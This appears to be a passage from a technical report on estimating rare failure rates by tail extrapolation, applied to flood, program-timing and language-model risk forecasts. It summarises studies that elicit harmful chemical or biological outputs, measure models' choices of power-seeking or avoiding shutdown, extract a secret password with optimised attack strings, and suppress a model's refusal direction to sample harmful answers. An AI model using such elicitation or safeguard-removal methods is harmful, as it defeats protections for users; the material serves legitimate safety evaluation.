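A river or weather station provides only one record, so nobody can check how far an interval is from the truth, but a climate model can be run thousands of times. *On the uncertainty of long-period return values of extreme daily precipitation* (2024) used 2,346 simulations of the same year over the western United States and southwestern Canada. The study grouped them into samples of 25 to 200 years, estimated the rainfall exceeded once in 20 to 200 years from each sample, and measured how much the estimates varied.

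At the smallest sample sizes, the delta method slightly understated this variation, and two versions of the bootstrap substantially overstated it. This comparison is between standard deviations, so it does not contradict the poor coverage of symmetric intervals, which miss the true value mostly on one side.

Even with all 2,346 years of data, two ways of fitting the same distribution and a simple count gave different levels for return periods of 100 years or more in the desert Southwest, where a few intense monsoon storms dominate the extremes. For return periods of 200 years or more, some estimates fell outside the other methods' 95% intervals. None of these return periods exceeded 1,000 years, so the estimates differed within the range of the data.

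The fitted shapes averaged 0.10 to 0.18 in three of the four regions. A positive shape implies that rainfall grows without limit as the return period increases, which is physically impossible. The researchers conclude that such a fit may not be suitable for very long return periods. Their test is also limited because all the simulations come from one climate model with the same ocean temperatures, so it measures the sampling error of each method but not the error of the climate model.

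### Program timing

The longest routine extrapolations are in program timing. In a flight computer or a car's brake controller, a program has to finish before a deadline, but its running time varies with its inputs and the state of the hardware. Some engineers time a few hundred to a few thousand runs, fit an extreme-value distribution to the longest times, and report the time that a run has a probability of about 10^-12 of exceeding. The scheduler then reserves at least that much time for each run.

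Suppose an engineer times 3,000 runs of a program and keeps the longest 100. The threshold is 10 milliseconds, the fitted scale is 0.1 milliseconds, and the extrapolation factor is 3 × 10^10.

| Shape | Estimated time exceeded once in 10^12 runs |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10.9 ms |
| 0 | 12.4 ms |
| 0.1 | 20.3 ms |

If the engineer fixes the shape at 0, the 95% interval runs from 11.9 to 12.9 milliseconds, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the shape. Raising the shape by one standard error, 0.1, would add almost 8 milliseconds to the estimate. The longest of the 3,000 runs would typically take 10.5 milliseconds.

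Critics also question whether the runs are random draws. A program repeats its behavior when its inputs and the hardware state are the same, so the fitted distribution partly describes how the engineer chose the tests. Some designers randomize the hardware, for example with caches that place data at random, so that repeated runs are closer to independent draws, but this doesn't help with untested inputs.

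Rare slow modes are a further problem in program timing, equivalent to a second population of storms. Suppose an unlucky arrangement of data in the cache occurs in one run in 100,000 and doubles the running time. A test of 3,000 runs would miss it 97% of the time, and the fitted tail would then not account for it. Such runs would still happen 10 million times as often as the target probability allows.

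The traditional alternative is static analysis, which derives an upper bound on the running time from the program's code and a model of the processor. Like the Probable Maximum Flood, the bound has no probability attached. It can be far above any time that occurs in practice, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the processor model. Engineers can also add a watchdog timer, which stops a program that runs too long and starts a fallback, so an overrun need not cause a failure.

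### Counterparts for language models

Pooling data has the closest counterpart in estimating risks from user queries. A developer could estimate the shape of the risk-score distribution from a much larger set of generated queries, or from many similar behaviors, and use realistic queries only for the scale and threshold. If this gave the shape a standard deviation of 0.018, as in the Dutch work, the upper limit in the running example would fall from 15,000 to about 50 per billion. The developer would first need evidence that the scores of generated and real queries differ only by a shift and a rescaling. The Dutch researchers could support their pooling with the physics of storms, but no comparable argument is available for user queries.

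Experience with similar quantities may not, by itself, determine the shape parameter precisely enough. Jonathan and colleagues list reported shape parameters for storm waves of −0.4 to −0.1 in the northern North Sea, −0.1 to 0.1 in the South China Sea and −0.1 to 0.05 in the Gulf of Mexico. Each range is at least twice as wide as the 95% range in the Dutch analysis.

Historical records correspond to logs from earlier models, which can cover billions of real queries. These logs are most useful for finding types of failure that the evaluation set lacks. The 1951 rainfall could have been useful in the same way. The failure rates in the logs may not carry over to a new model, which can respond differently to the same query. A developer who reanalyzes the data after an incident also faces the stopping problem from Venezuela, because the incident prompted the analysis.

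An unbounded risk score has no equivalent of a physical upper limit. A developer can limit what the system is able to do, for instance by giving it no means of sending messages. The probability of a harmful message then depends on whether that restriction holds, which the risk scores do not measure. A monitor that blocks bad outputs resembles the watchdog timer, but it can miss a harmful answer, whereas the timer can detect an overrun with certainty.

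Hydrologists' cap on extrapolation can be applied directly to language models. With a limit of 100 times the sample size, 10,000 queries would support estimates down to one in a million. In the running example that is d = 10,000, where the full formula gives a 95% half-width of 2.9 decades if the shape is estimated from the data. To reach one in a billion, the developer would have to score 10 million queries. Hydrologists chose their limits from experience with floods, so the factor of 100 isn't necessarily right for language models, and a developer would need to set it by testing forecasts against larger sets of queries.

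## How accurate language-model forecasts have been, and the intervals they imply

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, the kind of test needed to set a limit on extrapolation. Many forecasts were close when the deployment was 10 to 900 times the size of the evaluation set, but the researchers published no confidence intervals. Their method fits only ten points, so a 95% interval for a one-in-a-billion failure rate spans more than eight orders of magnitude, even if the tail is exactly exponential.

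### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

The method takes the ten highest scores, −ln(−ln q), in the evaluation set and estimates each one's tail probability from its rank, so the third highest of 1,000 scores gets about 3 in 1,000. The forecaster then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, with the log tail probability as a function of the score, and extends it to rarer queries.

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to elicit information about making or using it. Jones and colleagues ran the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it. A separate test used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned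 action, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown.

The baseline in the table fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Errors are average absolute errors in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast quantity | Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Error, ten-point line | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
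| Share of queries above a fixed elicitation probability, keyword | 100 to 1,000 | share in the full pool | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the 72% contribute at most 0.72 to the overall average.

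Errors that large arise partly because ln q = −e^(−score), so an error in the score multiplies the logarithm of q and changes small probabilities by the largest factors. If the true value is one in 10 billion, a forecast that is 0.5 too high on the score gives about one in a million. The same error turns 50% into 66%. The harmful sentences had such small probabilities that the absolute errors were all below 0.02, even though the errors in orders of magnitude were large. The misaligned choices had much higher probabilities, which helps explain the error of only 0.06 in the last row.

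The second row is the closest match to the running example because it concerns a tail probability, the share of queries above a fixed level. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when fewer than one query in n exceeded the level, where n is the size of the evaluation set. The pool had 100,000 queries, so with n = 1,000 the extrapolation factor d was between 10 and 1,000. Ten exceedances from an exactly exponential tail would produce an average absolute error of about 0.25 decades at d = 10 and 0.76 at d = 1,000. The observed error of 0.76 is at the top of that range, so random error in the ten points could account for most of it.

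Averaging the log forecasts from 1,000 random evaluation sets cut the error from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude. A developer has only one evaluation set and can't average this way. Averaging removes most of the random error, so much of the remaining error is systematic. An interval built from ten points accounts only for the random error.

The third row reaches 500,000 deployment queries, but at most 100,000 of them were distinct, because Jones and colleagues simulated larger deployments by drawing queries from the pool with replacement. No simulated deployment could contain a query riskier than the worst in the pool, which they note slightly understates the true risk. These results therefore do not test the line beyond one query in 100,000.

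A smaller experiment measured elicitation probabilities by sampling, as a developer would have to do for most behaviors. It sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query when fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful answer. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed 0.5.

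### The interval for ten points

Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they say requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a log-log plot.

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 queries, uses the ten highest and assumes that the tail is exponential. The threshold u is then the 11th highest score, and k/n is 1 in 100, as in the running example. The target is again one in a billion, so d is 10^7 and ln d is 16.1. As before, 2kσ̂/σ follows a chi-squared distribution, now with only 20 degrees of freedom. Its middle 95% runs from 9.59 to 34.17, so

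0.48 ≤ σ̂/σ ≤ 1.71.

The estimate puts the failure level at 16.1 fitted scales above the threshold. If the true scale is σ, the tail probability at that level is

p = 0.01 · exp(−16.1 · σ̂/σ).

Putting in the two limits gives an interval from 1.1 in 10^14 to 4.4 in a million. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, this ranges from one failure in 95 years to about 11,500 a day.

| Target probability | Extrapolation factor d | 95% interval | Width in decades |
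|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^2 | 3.8 in a million to 1.1 in 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^3 | 7.5 in 100 million to 3.6 in 10,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a million | 10^4 | 1.5 in a billion to 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 10^7 | 1.1 in 10^14 to 4.4 in a million | 8.6 |

Going from 100,000 queries to a billion more than doubles the width of the interval, though the step looks short on a log-log plot. The width depends only on d. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues could check, from 100 queries to 90,000, has a d of about 9,000, close to the value in the third row.

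Scoring more queries helps less than one might expect if the fit still uses only the ten highest scores. With 10,000 queries, as in the running example, those ten give an interval from 5.6 in 10^14 to 1.3 in a million. The 100 highest scores from the same queries give an upper limit of 20 in a billion, about 65 times lower. The argument for using only ten is that they lie further into the tail, where the exponential form should fit better.

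All of these intervals assume that the shape is exactly zero. Ten points are too few to justify that assumption, since the standard error of a shape estimated from them is about 0.32. A shape of 0.32 with the same scale would put the failure rate at 34 per million, about eight times the upper limit in the table. Müller and Wang's fixed-k intervals are meant for samples this small, but they would be far wider than 8.6 orders of magnitude unless the developer restricted the shape in advance.

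The chi-squared interval is also somewhat too narrow for the published method, because the regression line gives a noisier estimate of the scale than the average exceedance does.

### How far the fitted line misses on an ideal tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out the error of the ten-point line mathematically. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs among N deployment queries. The difference has three main parts:

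- A noise term, which has the same distribution for every model apart from the scale of the tail.
- A curvature term, which depends on how the tail bends. A tail lighter than exponential makes the forecast too high and a heavier one makes it too low.
- An occupancy term, which appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack. It always makes the forecast too low.

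For an exponential tail only the noise term is left. To write it down, they define the depth of a score as −ln of its true tail probability, so a score that one query in 1,000 exceeds has a depth of 6.9. The forecast error, in units of the scale σ, is then

ξ = D̄ + (y − ū) · W − D_top.

Here D̄ is the average true depth of the k highest evaluation scores, and ū is the average depth that the fit assigns to them from their ranks. The forecaster reads the line at depth y = ln N. D_top is the true depth of the highest deployment score. W measures how fast the fitted line rises compared with the true tail, and equals 1 when the slope is right:

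W = Σ(D_i − D̄)² / Σ(u_i − ū)(D_i − D̄),

where D_i is the true depth of the i-th highest evaluation score and u_i is the depth assigned to it.

None of these quantities depends on the model, because the true tail probability of a random query is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of scores, so the depths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

Schwarzer and Niekum evaluate the formula for an experiment with 44 evaluation queries, 891 deployment queries and a line through ten points. The average of ξ is +1.0, so the forecast is one scale unit too high on average. The mean square of ξ is 10.4, so the typical error is 3.2 scale units. Each unit corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in the tail probability, which makes the typical error about a factor of 25.

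The upward bias has two main causes. First, the fit places the highest of n scores at depth ln(n + 1), but its true depth is about 0.58 greater on average. The discrepancy is smaller for lower-ranked scores, so the fit packs the top points too closely together in depth and the line rises too fast. In this experiment, the misplacement adds 1.08 scale units to the forecast. Second, the fit regresses the log probability on the score and then solves for the score, instead of regressing the score on the log probability. This steepens the line further and adds 0.50 scale units. Reading the line at ln N, which is 0.58 less than the average depth of the highest deployment score, offsets part of the bias.

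Schwarzer and Niekum also derive corrections that remove the bias exactly and, at these sizes, reduce the mean square from 10.4 to about 7. No method that uses only the ten highest scores, and gives the same answer when the scores are shifted or rescaled, can reduce it below 5.1.

### Growth with the size of the deployment

The slope error W is multiplied by y − ū, the distance from the middle of the ten points to the target. Every factor of ten in deployment size adds 2.3 to this distance. With ten points W averages 1.32, so each factor of ten raises the average over-prediction by 0.73 scale units. For large evaluation sets, the bias is

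0.318 · ln R + 0.061,

where R is the number of deployment queries per evaluation query.

The table applies these results to longer extrapolations. The third column is approximate. It estimates how fast the variance grows from the mean squares of 10.4 and 7.3 that Schwarzer and Niekum report for reading the same line at two depths. The last column uses the standard minimum-variance unbiased forecast, which they give for comparison.

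| Deployment queries per evaluation query | Average over-prediction | Typical error, ten-point line | Typical error, best unbiased forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the evaluation set has 1,000 queries and the deployment has a billion. The highest deployment score is about 14 scale units above the highest evaluation score, and the typical forecast error is 10 units. On average, the line forecasts a score that a deployment would need about 86 billion queries to reach.

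These are prediction errors, so intervals based on them are wider than a confidence interval for the level that one query in N exceeds. Random variation in which queries arrive after release adds 1.6 to the mean squared error at any deployment size. That is about a sixth of the total of 10.4 in the experiment with 44 and 891 queries. At a million deployment queries per evaluation query, it is only about 2% of a total of about 100, and nearly all of the error comes from the fitted line.

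Jones and colleagues also observed an upward bias. Their forecasts of the worst query were too low only 34% of the time. When they used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so when extrapolating further. They leave this bias to future work, and the formula for ξ explains at least part of it.

The forecasts are too high on average, but the typical error is more than twice as large as the bias in every row of the table, so many individual forecasts will still be too low. A developer therefore can't rely on the bias as a safety margin. It also doesn't protect against curvature or missing kinds of queries.

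### Under-prediction on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the ten-point method's approach on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and defined the elicitation probability as the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They ran eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven.

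The noise term cannot explain the consistent under-prediction. Schwarzer and Niekum computed its bias for 49 combinations of 5 to 50 fitted points and 2 to 1,000 deployment queries per evaluation query. The bias ranged from −0.07 to +3.11 scale units, so noise alone would make forecasts nearly right or too high on average. The under-prediction suggests heavier-than-exponential tails, missing kinds of prompts, or both. The eleven results are weaker evidence than eleven independent tests would be, because the prompts all come from one dataset.

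For Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a line to the 50 highest scores among 250 prompts and forecast the highest score among 2,050 others, a deployment set only eight times the size of the evaluation set. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this set of prompts because its error was large (the ninth-largest under-prediction among 40 sets). Over 200 random splits of the same prompts, the typical error was still 1.5 orders of magnitude.

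The difference from the earlier results may come from the queries. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance by giving one model one instruction, which probably made the queries fairly uniform. Real users write many kinds of prompts, and a rare kind can be the most dangerous. In the running example, a kind that makes up one in 100,000 queries would be missing from 10,000 evaluation queries 90% of the time, but would appear about 10,000 times in a billion deployment queries.

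Schwarzer and Niekum built an artificial version of this case. A system prompt gives the model a password to keep secret, and the queries try to extract it. About 0.32% of the queries end in a string that an algorithm optimized to break the model. A set of 44 evaluation queries has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 deployment queries has a 94% chance of containing at least one. For one password in a harder version of the setup, the typical forecast error over random splits was 5.3 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only 20 times the size of the evaluation set. The paper also shows that two query distributions can differ by an arbitrarily large amount far enough into the tail, no matter how close they are by two standard measures of distance.

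They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment part. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

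Such training can straighten the tail, but it doesn't remove the noise in the ten fitted points. Schwarzer and Niekum estimate that a perfectly straight tail would have cut the squared error on those WildChat prompts by a factor of only 6.2, even with 50 fitted points. About 87% of the error left on a straight tail was random variation between splits. In a calculation on larger sets of WildChat prompts, the largest possible reduction was a factor of between 1.7 and 3.7 with ten fitted points, and a factor of 88 with 1,000. They tested the training only at ratios of 8 to 20 deployment queries per evaluation query, so its effect at a billion queries is unknown.

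### Measuring an elicitation probability

So far the scores have been exact, which is possible when the behavior is one fixed sentence or word. When a behavior can take many forms, the developer has to sample answers and count the bad ones, which adds sampling error.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that finding harmful replies can take many samples. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models with safety training. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply, depending on the model. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% had produced at least one.

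They reduce the cost by importance sampling. The developer makes an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, for example by suppressing the direction associated with refusals. The unsafe version gives harmful answers much more often. Each sampled answer then gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the sampler draws m answers a₁, ..., a_m, and h(a) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

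q̂ = (1/m) Σ h(a_i) · P_original(a_i) / P_unsafe(a_i).

The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. Its variance depends on how closely the unsafe version's failures resemble the original's. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original after the first few words, and search for the settings that should give the lowest variance. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

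The method has limits that matter for a tail fit. It needs the model's weights. It produces estimates as low as 10^(−12), but ten thousand ordinary samples cannot check estimates far below one in 10,000. An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same way as the original. If the estimate for a query with a true probability of one in 1,000 is ten times too low, the query's score drops by 0.29.

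The classifier that labels answers as harmful also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, no query will appear to have an elicitation probability much below 0.1%, which will distort the lower part of the fitted tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly proposes using more accurate elicitation probabilities in the forecasts, but obtains them with a different rare-event method. Its experiments cover a narrower problem, with random inputs and a model that always picks its most likely next word.

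### What measurement noise does to the interval

With m ordinary samples, the standard error of the score is approximately

s = √((1 − q)/(q·m)) / |ln q|.

With 100 answers and elicitation probabilities between 3% and 60%, the measurement noise in the score is 0.12 to 0.16. In a calculation for their WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum use a tail whose scale on this score is 1/6, or 0.17. For that tail, the noise would be nearly as large as the scale.

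Noise raises the upper tail because queries are more common at lower scores. More queries move up past any given level by luck than move down past it. If the true tail is exponential and the noise is roughly normal with a constant standard deviation s, the tail of the measured scores has the same slope as the true one, but every tail probability is too high by a factor of

exp(s²/(2σ²)).

With s = 0.15 and σ = 1/6, the factor is 1.5.

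The developer can divide by this factor, but the correction depends on σ, which ten points determine only to within a factor of about two in each direction. The corrected tail probability is

ln p = ln(k/n) − (x − u)/σ − s²/(2σ²).

Both terms that contain σ change in the same direction. The correction is a factor of 3.3 at the lower limit of the interval, where σ is small, and only 1.1 at the upper limit, where σ is large. For 1,000 queries and a target of one in a billion, the interval becomes about 3 in 10^15 to 4 in a million, so its width grows from 8.6 to 9.1 orders of magnitude.

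The added width is proportional to s², so it is inversely proportional to the number of answers per query. It would be about 1 decade with 50 answers and 0.1 decades with 500. At this distance, the noise matters much less than having only ten points.

This calculation fails when the elicitation probabilities are small. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer will probably produce none in 100 samples, and an estimate of zero has no finite score. If even the ten worst queries in the evaluation set are like this, the developer cannot fit a line. Jones and colleagues suggest concentrating the sampling on the queries that look most dangerous, because only the highest scores are used to fit the line. But a developer who judges queries from only a few early answers can drop one that belongs in the top ten.

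The scores also vary with wording. Angell and colleagues asked a model to rewrite 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it rose from 5 in 10^12 to 1.5 in 1,000. An interval for the tail is meaningful only if the evaluation set samples wordings as users will, which a benchmark with a single wording per request does not do.

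### Forecasts without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query in a larger set. Their formula for the chance that at least one of N new queries has an elicitation probability above a level τ is

1 − F(τ)^N,

where F(τ) is the probability that a single query falls at or below τ. They estimate F(τ) by the share of evaluation queries at or below τ, with no curve fitted to the tail. The rewritten requests made 7,725 queries, of which they used a random 30% for evaluation and 70% as the simulated deployment. The forecasts agreed well with the deployment set at various levels.

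This test involves almost no extrapolation, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. A random split also puts rewrites of the same request in both sets, with about seven or eight per request in the evaluation set, so few deployment queries were about anything new.

The formula can't extrapolate beyond the highest evaluation score. If none of the roughly 2,318 evaluation queries exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of deployment queries. But by the 3/n bound, the true share of queries above τ could be as high as 1.3 in 1,000, which would give a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 5,400 deployment queries exceeds τ.

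Simulating realistic use on a larger scale has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviors occur on prompts like those users send, and notes that it loses resolution when events are rare enough. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. That would replace the fixed harmful sentences with a better measure of risk, but the interval would still depend on the number of fitted points, the distance to the target and the assumed shape.

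## Whether an interval at a billion queries can settle a decision

An interval settles a decision when every value inside it leads to the same choice. In the running example, no method gives an interval narrow enough to show whether a model will fail less than once in a billion queries, but the same scores show that it will probably fail less than once in 10,000.

### Expected failures in a billion queries

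Multiplying the limits for p by a billion gives a range for the expected number of failures in a billion queries, which is about nine hours of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. Every fitted tail in the table has a point estimate of one failure. The last column shows the strictest tolerance that the upper limit meets.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit | Strictest tolerance met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape fixed at 0, 100 highest of 10,000 scores | 0.04 | 20 | 1 in 50 million |
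| Shape fixed at 0, ten highest of 10,000 scores | 0.00006 | 1,300 | 1 in 750,000 |
| Shape fixed at 0, ten highest of 1,000 scores | 0.00001 | 4,400 | 1 in 230,000 |
| Shape estimated, 100 highest, bootstrap percentile | 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Shape estimated, 100 highest, profile likelihood | 0 | 9,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Shape estimated, 100 highest, uniform prior | 0 | 15,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
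| No tail model, 10,000 queries without a failure | 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

The last row is a one-sided limit and the others are two-sided, but this matters little compared with the differences between rows. If the developer tolerates one failure in a billion queries, every interval in the table includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates.

If a tolerance of one failure is a limit on the average number of failures, p must be at most one in a billion. If the developer instead wants to be 95% sure of seeing no failure at all, the expected number must be below about 0.05, so p must be below about one in 20 billion. The estimate in the running example is 20 times too high for that stricter target, even if it is exactly right.

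### When the interval decides

If the interval's upper limit is below the tolerance, the developer can treat the failure rate as acceptable. If the lower limit is above the tolerance, the developer can treat the rate as too high. If the tolerance lies inside the interval, the developer can't conclude either from the scores. When a 95% interval has its stated coverage and misses the true rate equally often on each side, it leads to each kind of wrong decision at most 2.5% of the time.

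Suppose the behavior is a minor one, such as refusing a harmless question, and the developer tolerates it once in 10,000 queries. The profile likelihood interval runs from 0 to 9 per million. It has no lower end on a log scale, but its upper limit is one eleventh of the tolerated rate, so the developer can release the model. Without a tail model, the developer would need 30,000 queries with no failures to make the same decision.

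This decision also holds if the tail bends as sharply as possible beyond the highest score, which gives a failure rate of 55 per million. It does not hold if the evaluation set is missing a kind of query that makes up one query in 5,000 and always fails. These queries alone would produce twice the tolerated failure rate, and an evaluation set of 10,000 would contain none of them 14% of the time.

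Suppose the behavior is giving usable instructions for a weapon, and the tolerance is one in a billion. The estimate equals the tolerance, so no interval around it, however narrow, can show whether the true probability is above or below the tolerance. It is more useful to ask how far the estimate would have to be from the tolerance for the interval to settle the decision.

With 100 exceedances and the shape fixed at 0, the upper limit is 0.01 · exp(−0.814z), where z is the distance from the threshold to the failure level in units of the fitted scale. The limit is one in a billion at z = 19.8, where the estimate is 0.01 · exp(−19.8), or one in 40 billion. The table gives the same figures for other fits.

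| Fit | Rate acceptable if the estimate is below | Rate too high if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Shape fixed at 0, 100 exceedances | 1 in 40 billion | 16 per billion |
| Shape fixed at 0, ten highest of 1,000 scores | 1 in 40 quadrillion | 800 per billion |
| Shape estimated, 100 exceedances | about 1 in 10^80 | about 9,000 per billion |

The last row assumes that the fitted shape is 0 and uses the profile interval for the one-in-a-billion level, which runs from about 7 to 180 scale units above the threshold. To show that the rate is acceptable, the developer would need a failure level more than 180 units above the threshold, when the highest of the 10,000 scores is typically 5.2 above it. Few risk scores have a failure level that high, so the developer could almost never show this with an estimated shape. The developer could still show that the rate is too high, so a tail fit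 is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one.

### Expected loss and the value of more queries

Unlike the interval rule, the expected-loss rule uses the whole posterior distribution to account for how likely each value of p is and how much harm it would do. If the developer would accept up to B failures in exchange for serving a billion queries, and every failure does the same harm, the developer should release the model when a billion times the posterior average of p is less than B.

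The posterior average number of failures is 3 with the shape fixed at 0, 50 with the normal prior of standard deviation 0.05, and 1,600 with the uniform prior. At B = 10, the developer should release only if the shape is known to be 0. At B = 100, the normal prior also supports release. The rule gives an answer even when the interval includes the break-even point. At B = 10 with the shape fixed at 0, for example, the interval is 0.04 to 20, but the average is well below the break-even point.

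Small doubts about the model can affect the decision because they can raise the expected loss much more than the interval's upper limit. Strigini (2025) notes in the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to authorize operation "are so often wrong". Suppose the developer is 99% sure of the exponential tail but sees a 1% chance that the true rate is 10 per million, for example because the evaluation set lacked a kind of query. The upper limit of the 95% credible interval rises only from 20 to about 27 failures, but the expected number rises from 3 to about 100.

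The same calculation shows the value of running more queries before deciding. A developer who could learn p exactly would cancel the release whenever the expected failures exceeded B. With the shape fixed at 0 and B = 10, this would happen with a probability of 7%, and the average saving would be 0.9 failures, so more testing is worth at most the harm of about one failure.

With the uniform prior, the developer would not release the model without more information. Learning p exactly would allow a release in nearly half the cases, with an average gain equivalent to about 4 failures. Additional data is more valuable here because the developer knows less. Real queries reduce the uncertainty without removing it, so their average gain is at most about 4 failures.

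An interval with a half-width of one decade needs about a million scored queries. If scoring each query takes 100 sampled answers, that is about 100 million answers, a tenth as many as the deployment itself would produce.

### The argument from software reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the reliability that flight software needs. The usual requirement is a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of 1 to 10 hours.

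If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in 10 hours, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so a real test would take longer.

They then considered reliability growth models. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, and the model extrapolates from a curve fitted to the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the flight requirement allows 2.8 failures per 10^15 inputs, about 11 orders of magnitude below the rate after the sixth fix.

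A straight line through the logarithms of the six rates predicts that programmers would reach the target after fixing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for five other programs ranged from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of years. Butler and Finelli concluded that the extrapolation does not remove the need for extremely long testing, even if the line is exactly right.

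Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously the dependability of software in the most critical roles. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognizes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not tightly enough for systems like avionics.

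Part of this argument does not apply to language models. Flight software runs continuously on expensive hardware, and Butler and Finelli say budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A chat query takes seconds, and a developer can run millions in parallel, so even the 3 billion failure-free queries needed for a bound of one in a billion would not take years. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

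For a language model, the obstacles are the cost of generating the answers and the work of judging them. Butler and Finelli also point out that a tester has to determine whether each output is correct. A classifier that wrongly flags one safe answer in 100,000 would flag 30,000 of the 3 billion, and people would have to check them all. If the classifier also misses failures, the failure rate could be higher than a clean result suggests.

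### What the tail assumption replaces

Tail extrapolation can estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by direct testing. A reliability growth model gets a new data point only when the program fails, so the last points take the longest to collect. A tail fit also uses data from the queries that pass.

The gain comes from an assumption about the shape of the tail. Without a tail model, establishing the one-sided profile limit of 4.4 per million would take 680,000 clean queries. If the developer also assumes that the shape is exactly 0, the limit falls to 13 per billion, which would take about 230 million clean queries without a tail model.

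So the assumption that the shape is 0 takes the place of more than 200 million queries. The only way to check this assumption directly is to count how many queries score near the failure level, which would take about a billion queries. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for what testing can establish by itself.

### Re-estimating during a staged release

A developer can shorten the extrapolation by releasing the model to a few users first, scoring their queries, refitting the tail and then expanding the release. The number of queries in each stage is the tolerated number of failures divided by the latest upper limit. The table shows three stages that each allow about one expected failure at the upper limit. It assumes that the developer scores every query, keeps the top 1% of scores and continues to find an exponential tail with an estimate of one in a billion.

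| Stage | Queries in the stage | Upper limit before the stage, per billion | Expected failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 million | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 500 million | 2 | 1 |

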